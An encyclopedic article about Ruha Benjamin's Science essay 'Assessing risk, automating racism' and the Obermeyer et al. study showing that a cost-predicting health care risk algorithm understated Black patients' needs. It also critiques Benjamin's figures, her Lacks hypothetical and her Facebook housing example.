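# Ruha Benjamin's essay "Assessing risk, automating racism" and the health care algorithm it discusses

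## The essay, its author and the study it accompanied

*Assessing risk, automating racism* is an essay by the sociologist Ruha Benjamin about racial bias in software that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra care. It appeared in *Science* on 25 October 2019 (volume 366, pages 421–422), in the same issue as the research article that prompted it, *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, by Ziad Obermeyer, Brian Powers, Christine Vogeli and Sendhil Mullainathan. They examined the software's predictions for almost 50,000 Black and White patients at one large academic hospital and found that Black patients were considerably sicker than White patients with the same score. The software predicted what patients would cost, and the health system spends less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Benjamin argued that the fault lay in the society that produced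 the cost data as well as in the decision to predict cost.

The essay appeared in the Perspectives section of Science, which the journal describes in its brochure as pieces on scientific developments written by scientists. A Perspective explains to readers from other fields what a new result means and why it might matter to them. According to a guide for authors by Manusights, the journal invites most Perspectives, and those tied to a paper in the same issue run to about 1,000 words. Benjamin's fills one page and part of the next.

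Benjamin's essay is a Perspective, a form of commentary, and contains no data of her own. Her description of the algorithm's behavior comes from Obermeyer and colleagues. Her wider claims about medicine, housing and the history of segregation rest on other literature. Ten of her thirteen references are books, most of them on race, medicine or technology.

Benjamin was then an associate professor of African American studies at Princeton University. According to her profile at Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, she studies the social dimensions of science, technology and medicine, as well as race and citizenship, knowledge and power. Her first book, *People's Science* (2013), was about stem cell research. Her second, *Race After Technology*, came out in the same year as the essay. In it she introduced the term "New Jim Code" for new technologies that reproduce existing inequities but that their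 makers promote, and the public sees, as more objective than the discrimination of an earlier era. The name plays on Jim Crow, the system of legal segregation in the American South, and on *The New Jim Crow*, Michelle Alexander's book about mass imprisonment.

Benjamin's term covers a wide range of designs. Some explicitly amplify racial hierarchies, many ignore social divisions and so replicate them, and others aim to correct racial bias but end up doing the opposite. The health care software took no account of race, so it belongs to the second group. Benjamin had developed the concept before the study appeared, and the study gave her a case in which researchers with inside access had measured the effect.

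### Care management and the score that rations it

The software selects patients for high-risk care management programs, which give people with complex needs extra nurses, appointments and coordination. Massachusetts General Hospital in Boston started one in August 2006 for patients on Medicare, the federal insurance that mainly covers older people. Kodner (2015) describes the program in *Managing high-risk patients*. Twelve nurse case managers worked alongside 190 primary care physicians, and each nurse looked after about 180 to 220 patients. The nurse assessed every patient, drew up a care plan with the physician, and kept in touch by telephone, at the doctor's office and, if necessary, at the patient's home. Much of the work was routine, such as reminding patients of appointments, arranging transport and finding out why somebody had missed a visit. An email and a pager message alerted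 the nurse when a patient came to the emergency department.

Patients in the Boston program had averaged 3.4 hospital stays a year and were taking more than twelve medications. Outside evaluators commissioned by Medicare found that the program reduced admissions and emergency visits and saved money, but had no effect on readmissions. Obermeyer and colleagues cite that evaluation as part of their evidence that health systems widely consider such programs effective.

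Nurses and appointment slots are expensive, so a hospital cannot offer them to everyone. In Boston, the participating practices had 15,230 Medicare patients, and the selection rules narrowed these to 2,619. The rules combined each patient's past costs with a risk score that Medicare had developed to set its payments to private health plans. Physicians who reviewed the resulting list agreed that it named their sickest and most complex patients. Hospitals and insurers also have a financial reason to find such people early, before a crisis puts them in the hospital. Benjamin attributes the spread of predictive tools to pressure from the Affordable Care Act, the health reform law of 2010, to hold down spending.

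A risk score is a number an algorithm gives each patient to rank patients by expected future need. The algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied computed the score from the previous year's insurance claims, which record a patient's age, sex, type of insurance, diagnoses, procedures, medications and costs. The developers had excluded race.

To build such a tool, developers pair each past patient's claims from one year with an outcome from the next. A statistical procedure then finds the combination of claims that best predicts that outcome, and the developers apply the same combination to patients whose outcomes are not yet known. The outcome they choose to predict is called the label. Here the label was a patient's total medical cost in the coming year.

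The hospital wanted to know patients' health needs, which insurance databases do not record directly, so cost served as a proxy, or measurable substitute. Obermeyer told Scientific American, in *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm*, that cost is attractive because it sums up a patient's needs efficiently, is included in many data sets, and can be used without cleaning the data first.

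Need is itself a proxy for how much a patient would benefit from the program. Ideally, a hospital would know who will benefit most, but that is a question about cause and effect, since it compares how a patient would fare with and without the extra care. Obermeyer and colleagues point out that health systems get around this difficulty by assuming that the patients with the greatest needs will benefit most. Cost is then used as a proxy for need, and the dispute over the algorithm mainly concerns this second step.

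The hospital in the study automatically identified patients with scores above the 97th percentile for enrollment in the program. It referred patients at or above the 55th percentile to their primary care doctor, who received background information from the patients' health records and insurance claims and a prompt to consider whether the program would help them.

A score that was too low could therefore harm a patient at either of two cutoffs. A very sick patient who scored just under the 97th percentile was not identified automatically and depended on the doctor's judgment. If the score fell below the 55th percentile, the doctor was not prompted either, and a busy doctor might never consider enrolling the patient. Enrollment also depended on doctors' responses and administrative rules (a patient could not be living in a nursing home, for instance), so enrolled patients made up only 1.3 percent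 of the yearly records in the sample.

An algorithmic audit is a systematic test of how an algorithm affects different groups of people. The algorithm's maker, a hospital that uses it or an outsider can carry one out. Outsiders are usually at a disadvantage because companies keep commercial algorithms secret. They can enter test cases and compare the results, as researchers did when they found that searches for distinctively Black names were more likely to bring up advertisements for arrest records. Outsiders can document a disparity this way, but they can only guess at its cause.

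Obermeyer and colleagues had access to the algorithm's input data, its scores, the outcome it was built to predict, and the patients' later health records. They had no contact with the manufacturer until they had finished the analysis. Benjamin stresses that such access is rare, and she opens her essay by observing that most analysts of these tools cannot identify the mechanism behind an unequal result.

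### The course of the essay

After reporting the finding, Benjamin asks the reader to imagine Henrietta Lacks, a Black mother of five who went to Johns Hopkins Hospital in 1951 with what proved to be cancer, being assessed by an automated tool that predicts cost. Lacks's cells later became a standard tool of biomedical research. In Benjamin's scenario, the tool underestimates the attention Lacks needs, staff discharge her, and she dies. The real Lacks was treated in the hospital's segregated wing and also died. Benjamin uses the parallel to connect Jim Crow medicine with the New Jim Code. She then turns to the data that developers feed into automated systems, which in health care reflect a history of segregated facilities, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. Her next example is housing, where Facebook let advertisers exclude people by race despite a 1968 federal law and the company's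 own policy. She also discusses the language used by researchers, including Obermeyer and colleagues, and writes that Black patients do not "cost less" so much as "they are valued less". She closes by calling for tools that examine how institutions produce risk.

### The vendor and the press

Neither the essay nor the study names the company that sold the software. Obermeyer and colleagues refer throughout to "the manufacturer", and Benjamin describes the software as one of the largest commercial tools that health insurers use. When Scientific American asked for comment, eight of the top American health insurers, two major hospitals and the Society of Actuaries declined.

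On 24 October, the day before the date on the printed issue, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal nevertheless identified the vendor as Optum, the health-services arm of UnitedHealth Group, according to *Racial Bias In Hospitals*, a press roundup by KFF Health News. Optum told the Post that it advises customers never to treat such tools as a substitute for a doctor's knowledge of the patient. This coverage tied the finding to one company, although Obermeyer and colleagues had insisted that the algorithm was typical of its industry. They said that similar tools are applied to roughly 200 million people in the United States each year.

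Benjamin also told the Post, in *Racial bias in a medical algorithm favors white patients* (Johnson, 2019), that she was struck by how many people still think "racism always has to be intentional and fueled by malice". She added that such people will not admit that a technology has racist effects unless they can find a bigot behind the screen. Her remark depends on the idea of structural racism, which is racial disadvantage that institutions produce in their ordinary working, whether or not anyone intends it. On that understanding, the software cannot be defended on the grounds that its inputs exclude race or that its designers acted in good faith.

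Obermeyer wasn't looking for someone to blame either. "This is not a story of good and evil", he told Scientific American, and he went on to speak of algorithms that work around social and cultural biases so that patients can benefit from the technology. He and Benjamin agreed that the harm could have happened without anyone intending it. He took this as a reason to get on with fixing the problem, while she still wanted people to call the result racism.

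## How predicting cost understated Black patients' needs

The algorithm predicted patients' costs for the next year well, but the hospital was wrong to treat those predictions as a measure of how much care each patient needed. Obermeyer and colleagues could show this because they had the patients' health records as well as their bills.

Their sample came from primary care patients whom the hospital treated from 2013 to 2015 under risk-based contracts, which give a health system a financial stake in its patients' costs. It contained 6,079 patients who identified as Black and 43,539 who identified as White and no other race. Their average age was 51, and 63 percent were women. Commercial insurers covered 71.2 percent of the sample, and Medicare covered the rest. For the year each score was supposed to predict, the researchers measured costs from insurance claims, and illness from diagnoses,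 laboratory results and blood pressure readings.

### The calibration test

There are several ways to define bias in a score, and a score generally cannot satisfy all of them at once. Obermeyer and colleagues chose calibration, because it fits how the hospital used the tool. A score is calibrated across two groups if people with the same score have the same average outcome, whichever group they belong to:

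E[Y | R, W] = E[Y | R, B]

Here E stands for the average, Y for the outcome, R for the risk score, and W and B for White and Black patients. The formula does not specify the outcome, and whether the algorithm appears biased depends on which one is used.

Black and White patients with the same risk score went on to have similar health care costs, so an audit of costs alone would have found almost nothing wrong with the algorithm. At the median score, costs were $5,147 for Black patients and $4,995 for White patients. In the top 5 percent of scores, they were $35,541 and $34,059.

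Judged by health, the algorithm was biased, because Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, where the hospital automatically identified patients for the program, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. Laboratory results also showed more severe diabetes, high blood pressure, kidney failure and anemia in Black patients than in White patients with the same score. Their long-term blood sugar measure (HbA1c) was 0.6 percentage points higher, a difference that earlier research links to 30 percent higher mortality. Their systolic blood pressure was 5.7 points higher, which corresponds to a 7.6 percent difference in mortality.

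### The gap between cost and illness

Both results can be true because the health system spent different amounts on equally ill patients. On average, it spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients than on White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Some conditions are more expensive to treat than others, so the researchers also controlled for the specific illnesses, which reduced the gap to $1,144. They attribute the gap to barriers to getting care and to the way the health care system treats Black patients.

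Black patients also had lower costs than White patients for inpatient surgery and outpatient specialists, but higher costs for emergency care and dialysis. They averaged more emergency visits a year (0.35, against 0.19 for White patients) and fewer outpatient visits.

Without any adjustment for health, Black patients in the sample cost an average of $8,442 a year, 12 percent more than the $7,540 for White patients. But they had 58 percent more active chronic conditions, an average of 1.90 compared with 1.20.

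Suppose that Carol, who is White, and Denise, who is Black, have the same four chronic conditions, equally severe. Carol sees her specialists regularly, and her care will cost $26,000 next year. Denise has more trouble getting appointments, and hers will cost $24,200. The algorithm doesn't use race, and suppose it predicts every patient's costs exactly. If the cutoff for automatic identification is $25,000, the hospital identifies Carol for the program, while Denise must rely on her doctor to act on a prompt. Denise gets the same score as Susan, a White patient with three conditions whose care will also cost $24,200.

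Obermeyer and colleagues call this label choice bias. It arises when the label differs from what one really wants to know by different amounts for different groups. If cost had misstated need at random, the ranking would have been less precise, but it would not have favored White patients. Because cost systematically understated Black patients' needs, predicting cost more accurately could not remove the error.

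Mullainathan and Obermeyer (2021), in *On the Inequity of Predicting A While Hoping for B*, argue that this kind of bias is harder to detect than others because developers normally test a model against the label they trained it on. Mhasawade, D'Amour and Pfohl (2024), in *A Causal Perspective On Label Bias*, formally define a proxy as biased if even the best possible prediction of it, made knowing each person's group, is miscalibrated for the true outcome. A developer who tries to make the cost predictions equally accurate for both groups, for instance by fitting a separate model to each, can therefore make the allocation of care less fair.

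Predicting cost was nevertheless a defensible choice. The program was partly meant to save money, and the patients with the highest future costs might well have benefited most from it. Predicting cost was also standard practice. When the Society of Actuaries compared the ten most widely used algorithms, including this one, it judged them by how accurately they predicted cost.

### What changed with a different label

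The study's best-known figure comes from a simulation in which the researchers replaced healthier White patients above a given cutoff with sicker Black patients from just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. With the cutoff at the 97th percentile, this raised the Black share of the selected group from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. The simulation measures how far the scores had departed from patients' health, but it does not forecast what a better algorithm would achieve, because it ranks patients by conditions recorded in the same year that an algorithm would have to predict.

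To find out what an actual algorithm could do, Obermeyer and colleagues trained three of their own on two-thirds of the hospital's data and tested them on the remaining third. All three used the same information, again without race, and differed only in the label they predicted. One predicted total cost, another avoidable cost (the cost of emergency visits and hospital stays), and the third the number of chronic conditions that would flare up. The table shows the share of all costs and conditions among patients each model placed at or above the 97th percentile, and how many of those patients were Black.

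| Label | Share of total costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label from total cost to chronic conditions nearly doubled the share of selected patients who were Black, from 14.1 to 26.7 percent. The hospital would have been somewhat less accurate at finding expensive patients, but almost as accurate at finding those likely to need emergency or hospital care. The selected patients would have accounted for 18.2 percent of avoidable costs instead of 18.7. Since these programs work mainly by preventing such emergencies, the cost label had little practical advantage.

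The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own national data for 3,695,943 commercially insured patients. According to Nature's *Millions of black people affected by racial bias in health-care algorithms* (2019), Optum got the same results. By one measure, Black patients in those data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. The researchers and the company then replaced the cost label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost, leaving the rest of the model unchanged. In this trial version, the excess fell to 7,758 conditions, a reduction of 84 percent.

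Such a change takes little programming. Obermeyer told Nature that it only requires rerunning the algorithm with another variable. He added, "But the hard part is: what is that other variable?" Health has no single measure, and each alternative in the table would select a different group of patients for the program.

### Doctors' decisions and Optum's reply

Doctors could enroll patients whom the score had ranked too low, but the researchers conclude that this made up for only a small part of the bias. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black. The researchers estimated that this share would have been 18.3 percent if the hospital had kept the same enrollment rate at each score level but picked patients at random within each level. A difference of this size could easily be chance (P = 0.83), so doctors may have corrected even less of the bias than the researchers conclude.

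Choosing the patients with the most predicted chronic conditions at each score level would have raised the Black share of the group to 26.9 percent. These simulations could not account for every administrative rule that affected enrollment, so the comparison is rough.

Morse's *Study finds racial bias in Optum algorithm* quotes Optum's statement defending its model. The company thanked the researchers for confirming that the model was "highly predictive of cost", but called both their conclusions and the hospital's use of the model "misleading". It said cost was only one of many pieces of information for selecting patients, and it again put the doctor's knowledge first.

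Optum was right that its model predicted cost well, but nobody had disputed that, and the bias depended on it. Its complaint about the hospital is stronger, because a hospital that automatically identifies everyone above a cutoff is relying heavily on the score. However, according to Obermeyer and colleagues, the algorithm's stated goal is to predict complex health needs so that health systems can target care. And at this hospital, the doctors' knowledge that Optum cited in its defense barely changed the racial makeup that the score had given the program.

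### Leaving out predictors

A developer who has only cost data cannot train a model to predict health instead. In *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*, Zanger-Tishler, Nyarko and Goel (2024) found that the developer may still do better by giving the model less information. This contradicts the usual advice to include all available data on the assumption that useless data will do no harm.

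Their argument starts from policing, where arrests serve as a proxy for crime. If two people have the same arrest record but one lives in a heavily policed neighborhood, that person has probably offended less, because it takes fewer offenses there to build up the same record. But that person is also more likely to be arrested again. Adding the neighborhood to the model therefore improves its predictions of arrest but worsens its predictions of crime.

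More generally, suppose a model uses a set of predictors X to predict a proxy Y′ in place of the true outcome Y, and a further predictor Z is available. If, among people who are alike in X, a higher Z goes with a higher Y′ but with a lower Y, or is unrelated to Y, then a model trained on Y′ will predict Y better without Z. Zanger-Tishler and colleagues prove this for models in which Z has a linear effect on the prediction. If the proxy differs from the true outcome only by random noise, the usual advice holds.

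They then turned to the hospital case, using the artificial data set that Obermeyer's team had released to protect patients' privacy. They trained two models to predict cost, one with 150 predictors, including past spending and demographic details such as race, and one with only the 128 that described current health. However many patients the program enrolled, the smaller model found more of those who would have at least three chronic diseases the following year, and it selected more Black patients.

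The result does not carry over directly to Optum's algorithm, which never used race. The smaller model also dropped past spending and demographics together, so the comparison doesn't separate their effects. The rule is also hard to apply, because a developer has to know how a predictor relates to actual need to tell whether it qualifies. A developer with good data on need could train the model to predict need instead, while others have to rely on assumptions.

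### Limits of the study

All the detailed results come from one health system. The manufacturer's replication shows that the pattern extends beyond that system, but it covered only people with commercial insurance. Neither analysis provides evidence about people who have no insurance or who rely on Medicaid alone, the public program for people with low incomes.

Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy (2019), in *Understanding racial bias in health using the Medical Expenditure Panel Survey data*, used a federal survey representing all American civilians living outside institutions to train a model to pick out the tenth of people likely to cost the most. It selected 10.7 percent of White respondents and 6.8 percent of Black respondents. The selected Black respondents had slightly more chronic conditions on average than the selected White respondents (5.2 against 4.9) and rated their own health as worse.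 The hospital study found a disparity in the same direction, but with a much larger difference in conditions.

The health measure, a count of chronic conditions, also depends on access to care, because a condition enters the records only if the patient sees a doctor and the doctor diagnoses it. In *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*, Coots, Linn and colleagues (2024) use diabetes as an example. A model trained on whether a doctor has ever diagnosed the disease will underestimate the risk in groups that see doctors less. If the hospital's records missed more illness among Black patients, the real gap at the 97th percentile was wider than the recorded 4.8 conditions against 3.8. The retrained model would then have understated their needs too, though by less than the cost model did. Laboratory values are a partial safeguard because they do not depend on a diagnosis, but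 someone still has to order the test.

The study shows which patients a different label would bring into the program, but not how much better off they would be.

### Benjamin's summary of the figures

Benjamin reports the central finding correctly, including that the tool would keep producing biased results as long as it predicted cost well. Some of her details are less precise than the paper's.

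Benjamin writes that recalibrating the tool to actual needs would identify "twice as many" Black patients. The simulation implies about 2.6 times as many (46.5 percent instead of 17.7). Her figure is closer to the result from the retrained models, where the share rose by a factor of 1.9. She also says this recalibration would be based on the number and severity of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues based both the simulation and the retrained model on the number of conditions. They measured severity through laboratory results, but used it to check the scores.

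Benjamin attributes the disparity to providers spending much less on Black patients "overall". In this hospital sample, they spent more on the average Black patient than on the average White patient, but less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. Her wording fits national spending better. In the survey that Singh and Natesan Ramamurthy analyzed, average spending in 2016 was about $4,000 for Black people and $5,900 for White people.

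Finally, Benjamin departs from the paper when she writes that the algorithm "used a proxy for race". In the study, cost is a proxy for health need. The difference affects how a developer would address the bias. A developer can try removing a proxy for race from a model's inputs, but the bias that Obermeyer and colleagues traced came from the outcome the model was built to predict.

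## Benjamin's argument from a faulty proxy to structural racism

None of these slips affects Benjamin's main argument. Obermeyer and colleagues traced the bias to the algorithm's use of cost as its label. Benjamin argues that cost understated Black patients' needs because American institutions treat Black people worse, and that software trained on those institutions' records perpetuates the unequal treatment.

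### History in the data

Benjamin argues that nobody has to intend the algorithm's bias, because the records it uses already contain the effects of segregated hospitals, racist medical teaching and unequal insurance. Sharif, García and colleagues likewise hold in *Racism and Structural Violence* (2022) that racism does not depend solely or primarily on what individuals intend. The study of the algorithm supports this part of Benjamin's argument, since the bias arose from an ordinary choice of label and the algorithm did not use race.

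The link to history is less direct. The patients' records date from 2013 to 2015, about half a century after the end of legal segregation, and everyone in the sample had insurance. Segregated wards and lack of insurance therefore cannot directly explain the spending gap. They may have contributed indirectly, by shaping where people live, what doctors believe and what patients expect of hospitals. Obermeyer and colleagues cite research on several such links, including psychological studies in which doctors judged Black patients' intelligence and pain tolerance differently. But neither they nor Benjamin measured how much each link contributed at this hospital.

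Benjamin also blames designers and buyers for "not thinking carefully about systemic racism". She has no evidence of what the designers considered. But Obermeyer and colleagues mention a fact that supports her criticism. Researchers have known for at least two decades that less is spent on Black patients than on White patients with the same needs. A developer who knew that literature would have had good reason to test a cost label for racial bias.

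The essay defines the New Jim Code as automated systems that "hide, speed, and deepen" discrimination while appearing neutral. The software did hide the inequality, since an audit of costs would have missed it. To show that it deepened the inequality, one would need to know whom the hospital would have chosen without a score. The study doesn't include that comparison, and doctors working without the software might have done better or worse. Black patients accounted for 11.9 percent of the yearly records and 17.7 percent of the group above the automatic cutoff. They were overrepresented relative to their share of the records, but still underrepresented given how sick they were.

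The concept also covers very different cases. *Discriminatory data*, a favorable review of *Race After Technology* in *Radical Philosophy*, retells two of them. Film manufacturers calibrated color film on White subjects only, so it distorted darker skin. Google Maps read the name of Malcolm X Boulevard aloud as "Malcolm Ten", and a Black user concluded that it had no Black engineers. Benjamin groups such cases because people still tend to treat them as one-offs, as Longworth complains in another review. But the mechanism that misreads a street name has little in common with a rule for rationing nurses, and a developer who learns that a tool belongs to the New Jim Code still has to find out what went wrong in it.

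### The Lacks hypothetical

In Benjamin's scenario, doctors test Henrietta Lacks and treat her with radium. The hospital then has her "digitally triaged", a phrase Benjamin takes from Virginia Eubanks's book *Automating Inequality*, and sends her home based on the result.

The real software picks out patients for help on top of their ordinary treatment, and the hospital did not use it to discharge anyone. It also works from a year of insurance claims, so it could hardly direct the care of someone who had just arrived with pain and bleeding. A cancer patient with too low a score would go without the nurse who arranges transport and follows up on missed visits. That can do serious harm, but it is very different from being turned out of the hospital.

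The historical half of the comparison is also incomplete. Lacks was a patient in the hospital's segregated wing, but radium was a standard treatment for cervical cancer in 1951. Her case is best known because doctors took cells from her tumor without her consent, which is a different injustice from worse treatment. Benjamin refers readers to Rebecca Skloot's *The Immortal Life of Henrietta Lacks* and two other works, but she does not argue that a White woman with the same cancer would have received better treatment or survived. The invented story and the true one both end in Lacks's death, but that alone does not show that racism caused either death.

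The scenario is more useful as an illustration of how data can carry past discrimination into new decisions. Suppose a segregated hospital spent less on its Black patients than on equally ill White patients, and then trained a model on its own bills to predict costs. Even if the hospital took down the segregation signs, deleted race from its records and applied one formula to everyone, patients whose bills were low because it had neglected them would still receive low scores. In this sense, Benjamin writes, Jim Crow practices "feed" the New Jim Code.

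### Housing advertisements on Facebook

Benjamin uses housing to argue that "top-down reform does not by itself dampen discrimination". The Fair Housing Act of 1968 prohibits discriminatory housing advertisements, yet she writes that social media platforms "today" let marketers exclude racial groups without penalty. Her source is an investigation that ProPublica published on 21 November 2017. Its reporters bought dozens of rental advertisements on Facebook and specified that Black people, Jews and other groups should not see them.

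Her description was out of date by October 2019. Facebook temporarily disabled racial exclusions eight days after the investigation appeared, according to Fortune's *Facebook Suspends Ad Targeting That Allows for Discrimination* (2017). When the National Fair Housing Alliance sued the company the following year, both the alliance and ProPublica (2018) found that Facebook was still blocking race as a category, but that they could exclude people interested in Telemundo, a Spanish-language television network.

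In March 2019, seven months before the essay, Facebook settled five discrimination lawsuits. It agreed to pay about $5 million, mostly for legal costs, ProPublica reported. Housing advertisers would no longer be able to target people by age, gender or ZIP code, and would have to choose from a few hundred interest categories instead of several thousand. Facebook would also remove the "multicultural affinity" option, according to the parties' joint statement, published by the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2019). The changes were due in September. Benjamin mentions a federal suit against Facebook but not this settlement. The federal action by then was a charge of discrimination, which the Department of Housing and Urban Development issued on 28 March 2019, according to the ACLU.

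Her conclusion holds in a narrower form. The 1968 act had been in force for decades, and Facebook had its own policy, but the company changed its system only after journalists tested it and civil rights groups sued. The NFHA's lawyer said fair housing advocates had not known about the problem until ProPublica exposed it. But the lawsuits relied on the act, so the law was necessary even though it took pressure from outside government to enforce it.

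The example also fits the New Jim Code less well than a later case against Meta, Facebook's parent company, because an advertiser who ticks a box to exclude African Americans is discriminating openly. In June 2022 the government sued Meta over the algorithms that decide which users see a housing advertisement. It alleged that the algorithms relied partly on characteristics protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* In this case the advertiser might not have wanted to exclude anyone. Meta settled within days. It paid $115,054, then the maximum civil penalty under the act, stopped using one advertising tool for housing, and built a system to reduce racial and other disparities in who sees the advertisements. In January 2023 the Justice Department said that court oversight would run until 27 June 2026.

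Benjamin's other housing example, a HUD rule that would make it harder to challenge algorithmic discrimination, remains more current than her Facebook example. The rule concerned disparate impact, the legal doctrine that a policy can be unlawful because of its discriminatory effects, even without proof of intent. According to the National Council of State Housing Agencies (NCSHA), HUD wrote the doctrine into its regulations in 2013, the Supreme Court confirmed in 2015 that the Fair Housing Act allows such claims, and the first Trump administration then revised the regulations. In January 2026 HUD proposed removing them (Federal Register, 2026). According to Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice*, repeal would leave the act's protections in place but could make them harder to enforce. In September 2026, when fourteen state attorneys general announced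 that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections, NFHA (2026) described the administration as still moving to eliminate the disparate impact standard.

### Two senses of proxy

In this passage on housing, Benjamin writes that the health care algorithm "used a proxy for race", but "proxy" usually has a different meaning in housing than in the study. An interest in Telemundo is a proxy for ethnicity, so an advertiser who may not select people by ethnicity can select them by television network and reach much the same result. In the study, cost was a proxy for health need. Facebook could stop the exclusion by deleting the Telemundo category, but the health care algorithm would still have predicted future costs even without past costs among its inputs.

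Benjamin's phrase is partly defensible because cost carries some information about race. Among equally ill patients, those with lower costs are somewhat more likely to be Black. When illness is not held equal, the relationship reverses in this sample, where the average Black patient cost more. Sharif and colleagues use "proxy" in the same sense when they explain the New Jim Code as colorblind coding that uses proxy indicators, such as educational status, which reflect racial hierarchies. Their explanation fits many biased tools, but not an algorithm whose main fault is the outcome it predicts.

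### The dispute over wording and causes

Benjamin writes that "labels matter" in the analysis of algorithms as well as in their design. She objects to language that locates the problem in Black patients, as when hospital staff call them "noncompliant" or researchers report that they lack trust. In her view, it is the medical industry that lacks trustworthiness. The name "Tuskegee study", which Obermeyer and colleagues use, also leaves out the U.S. Public Health Service, which observed Black men with syphilis for decades without treating them.

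Obermeyer and colleagues offer two explanations for the spending gap. One is poverty. Insured patients may still live far from a clinic, lack transport, be unable to leave a job or a child, or not know when to seek care, and these barriers affect Black patients more to the extent that race and poverty are correlated. The other is that race can affect spending directly, through discrimination by doctors or a worse relationship between doctor and patient. Their strongest evidence is a trial in Oakland, California, that randomly assigned Black patients to a Black or a White primary care provider. Those who saw a Black provider took up significantly more of the recommended preventive care.

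Benjamin quotes and rejects the sentence in which they sum up this second explanation. In her version, "something about the interactions that Black patients have with the healthcare system" leads to poor care. The printed article has "something about the interactions of Black patients with the health care system itself", and gives the result as reduced use of care. She may have quoted an earlier draft. But "itself", which her version lacks, puts more weight on the system, and her quotation also omits the opening of the sentence, which gives communication, trust or bias as the possible reasons.

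Benjamin says the researchers describe all this in "passive and sanitized" terms, which is true of some of their prose. The word "racism" never appears in the article, and saying that Black patients "generate lower costs" presents the patients as responsible for what a health system spent. Elsewhere the researchers are more direct. They write in the abstract that "we spend less money caring for Black patients", name discrimination as a possible cause, and note that some studies trace Black patients' distrust to Tuskegee. They also warn that labels in many fields contain errors that "reflect structural inequalities". Police data, for example, reflect heavier scrutiny of some groups, and supervisors' ratings in hiring data reflect racial and gender bias. Their language is cautious, but Benjamin is wrong that it hides the social causes.

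The disagreement about trust is smaller than it seems. Patients may avoid care because they distrust hospitals, and distrust them because hospitals have behaved badly. The Oakland result is compatible with both statements, since a Black doctor might win more trust, communicate better or treat Black patients better. The wording affects who has to act, because a hospital that sees distrust as the problem will try to persuade patients, whereas one that accepts Benjamin's description will have to examine its own conduct.

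Benjamin goes further than the evidence when she replaces "cost less" with "valued less". Spending is a poor measure of how much an institution values someone, because some spending, such as on emergency visits and dialysis, can result from neglect. Poverty also complicates the claim. A poor White patient who cannot get to a clinic will have low costs too, and the algorithm will underestimate that patient's needs. Benjamin could answer that racism helps explain why Black patients are more often poor, but that is a claim about jobs, housing and schools, and the study has no data on them.

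### If Black people were valued more

Near the end of the essay, Benjamin writes that if individuals and institutions valued Black people more, Black people would not "cost less", and the tool "might work similarly for all".

A change in attitudes would not be enough for this to happen. Even if every doctor treated Black and White patients alike, some patients would still lack transport or child care. Institutions would have to remove those barriers too, until equally ill patients received equally expensive care. Developers would then have to retrain the model on claims made after the change, because older claims would reflect the old spending.

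Even equal spending on equally ill patients would not guarantee equal treatment by the algorithm. With H for health need, C for cost and R for the risk score, the counterfactual supplies the first of these conditions, while a fair allocation requires the second:

E[C | H, W] = E[C | H, B]

E[H | R, W] = E[H | R, B]

The two can differ when one group is sicker on average, as Black patients were in this hospital, and when cost also depends on things other than illness. Suppose that 80 of 100 White patients have one chronic condition and 20 have three, while 50 of 100 Black patients have one and 50 have three. Within each race, half of the patients at each level of illness go to a cheap clinic and half to an expensive one. Treating one condition costs $5,000 at the cheap clinic and $10,000 at the expensive one, and treating three costs $10,000 and $20,000. Average spending at each level of illness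 is then the same for both races.

Patients who cost $10,000 either have one condition and use the expensive clinic or have three and use the cheap one. Among the White patients at this cost, 40 have one condition and 10 have three, an average of 1.4. Among the Black patients, 25 have one and 25 have three, an average of 2. An algorithm that predicts cost perfectly gives all of them the same score, although the Black patients are sicker on average.

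Benjamin is therefore right to say "might." If institutions had valued Black people equally for generations, the difference in illness might have shrunk as well, and her conclusion would then be easier to defend. But there is another way to make the tool fairer. The researchers and the manufacturer removed most of the measured bias by changing the label, while hospitals went on treating people as before.

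### What a structural cause adds

*Beyond Model Interpretability* (Smart and Kasirzadeh, 2024) uses the same algorithm to argue that a technical explanation of a model's output can be incomplete. Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel. A teacher decides in advance to award one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. Her original and thoughtful final does not fully explain her grade, because several students might have written such a final but only one could get an A. A full explanation must include the grading curve and how Mary did compared with the others. Smart and Kasirzadeh call this a socio-structural explanation, meaning one that explains an outcome by a person's position within a set of rules, institutions and resources.

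The hospital's cutoff resembles the curve because it automatically identifies the top 3 percent of scores, however many patients are seriously ill. A patient can miss it because others ranked higher. Smart and Kasirzadeh are more concerned with the costs behind the ranking. Standard methods for explaining a model would show that low past costs lowered a patient's score, but not why Black patients' costs were low for their level of illness. Smart and Kasirzadeh attribute those low costs to a history of exclusion, poor access to care and too little investment in Black communities.

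The statistical explanation was enough to repair this algorithm. Obermeyer and colleagues needed to know that cost understated Black patients' needs, but not why. The structural explanation is more useful for predicting where else the problem will occur. If the spending gap comes from lasting differences in access and treatment, rather than a quirk of one hospital's billing, other hospitals' cost data will contain it too, and so may other labels that depend on patients getting care.

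It does not show how much each cause contributes, so a hospital cannot use it to decide whether to spend money on transport, on recruiting Black doctors or on something else. Smart and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that such explanations are not always useful. They also claim that these explanations help people address the fundamental causes of a model's output, but their own proposals do not address those causes. In an invented example, a hiring model penalizes women for career gaps that often coincide with their childbearing years. They suggest limiting the weight of continuous experience, adding a measure of varied experience, training on more executives who took breaks, and having a person review candidates whom the model marks down for gaps. These proposals change the model or how the company uses it, but not the division of child care that produced the gaps.

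## What an audit should examine: the algorithm or the institution

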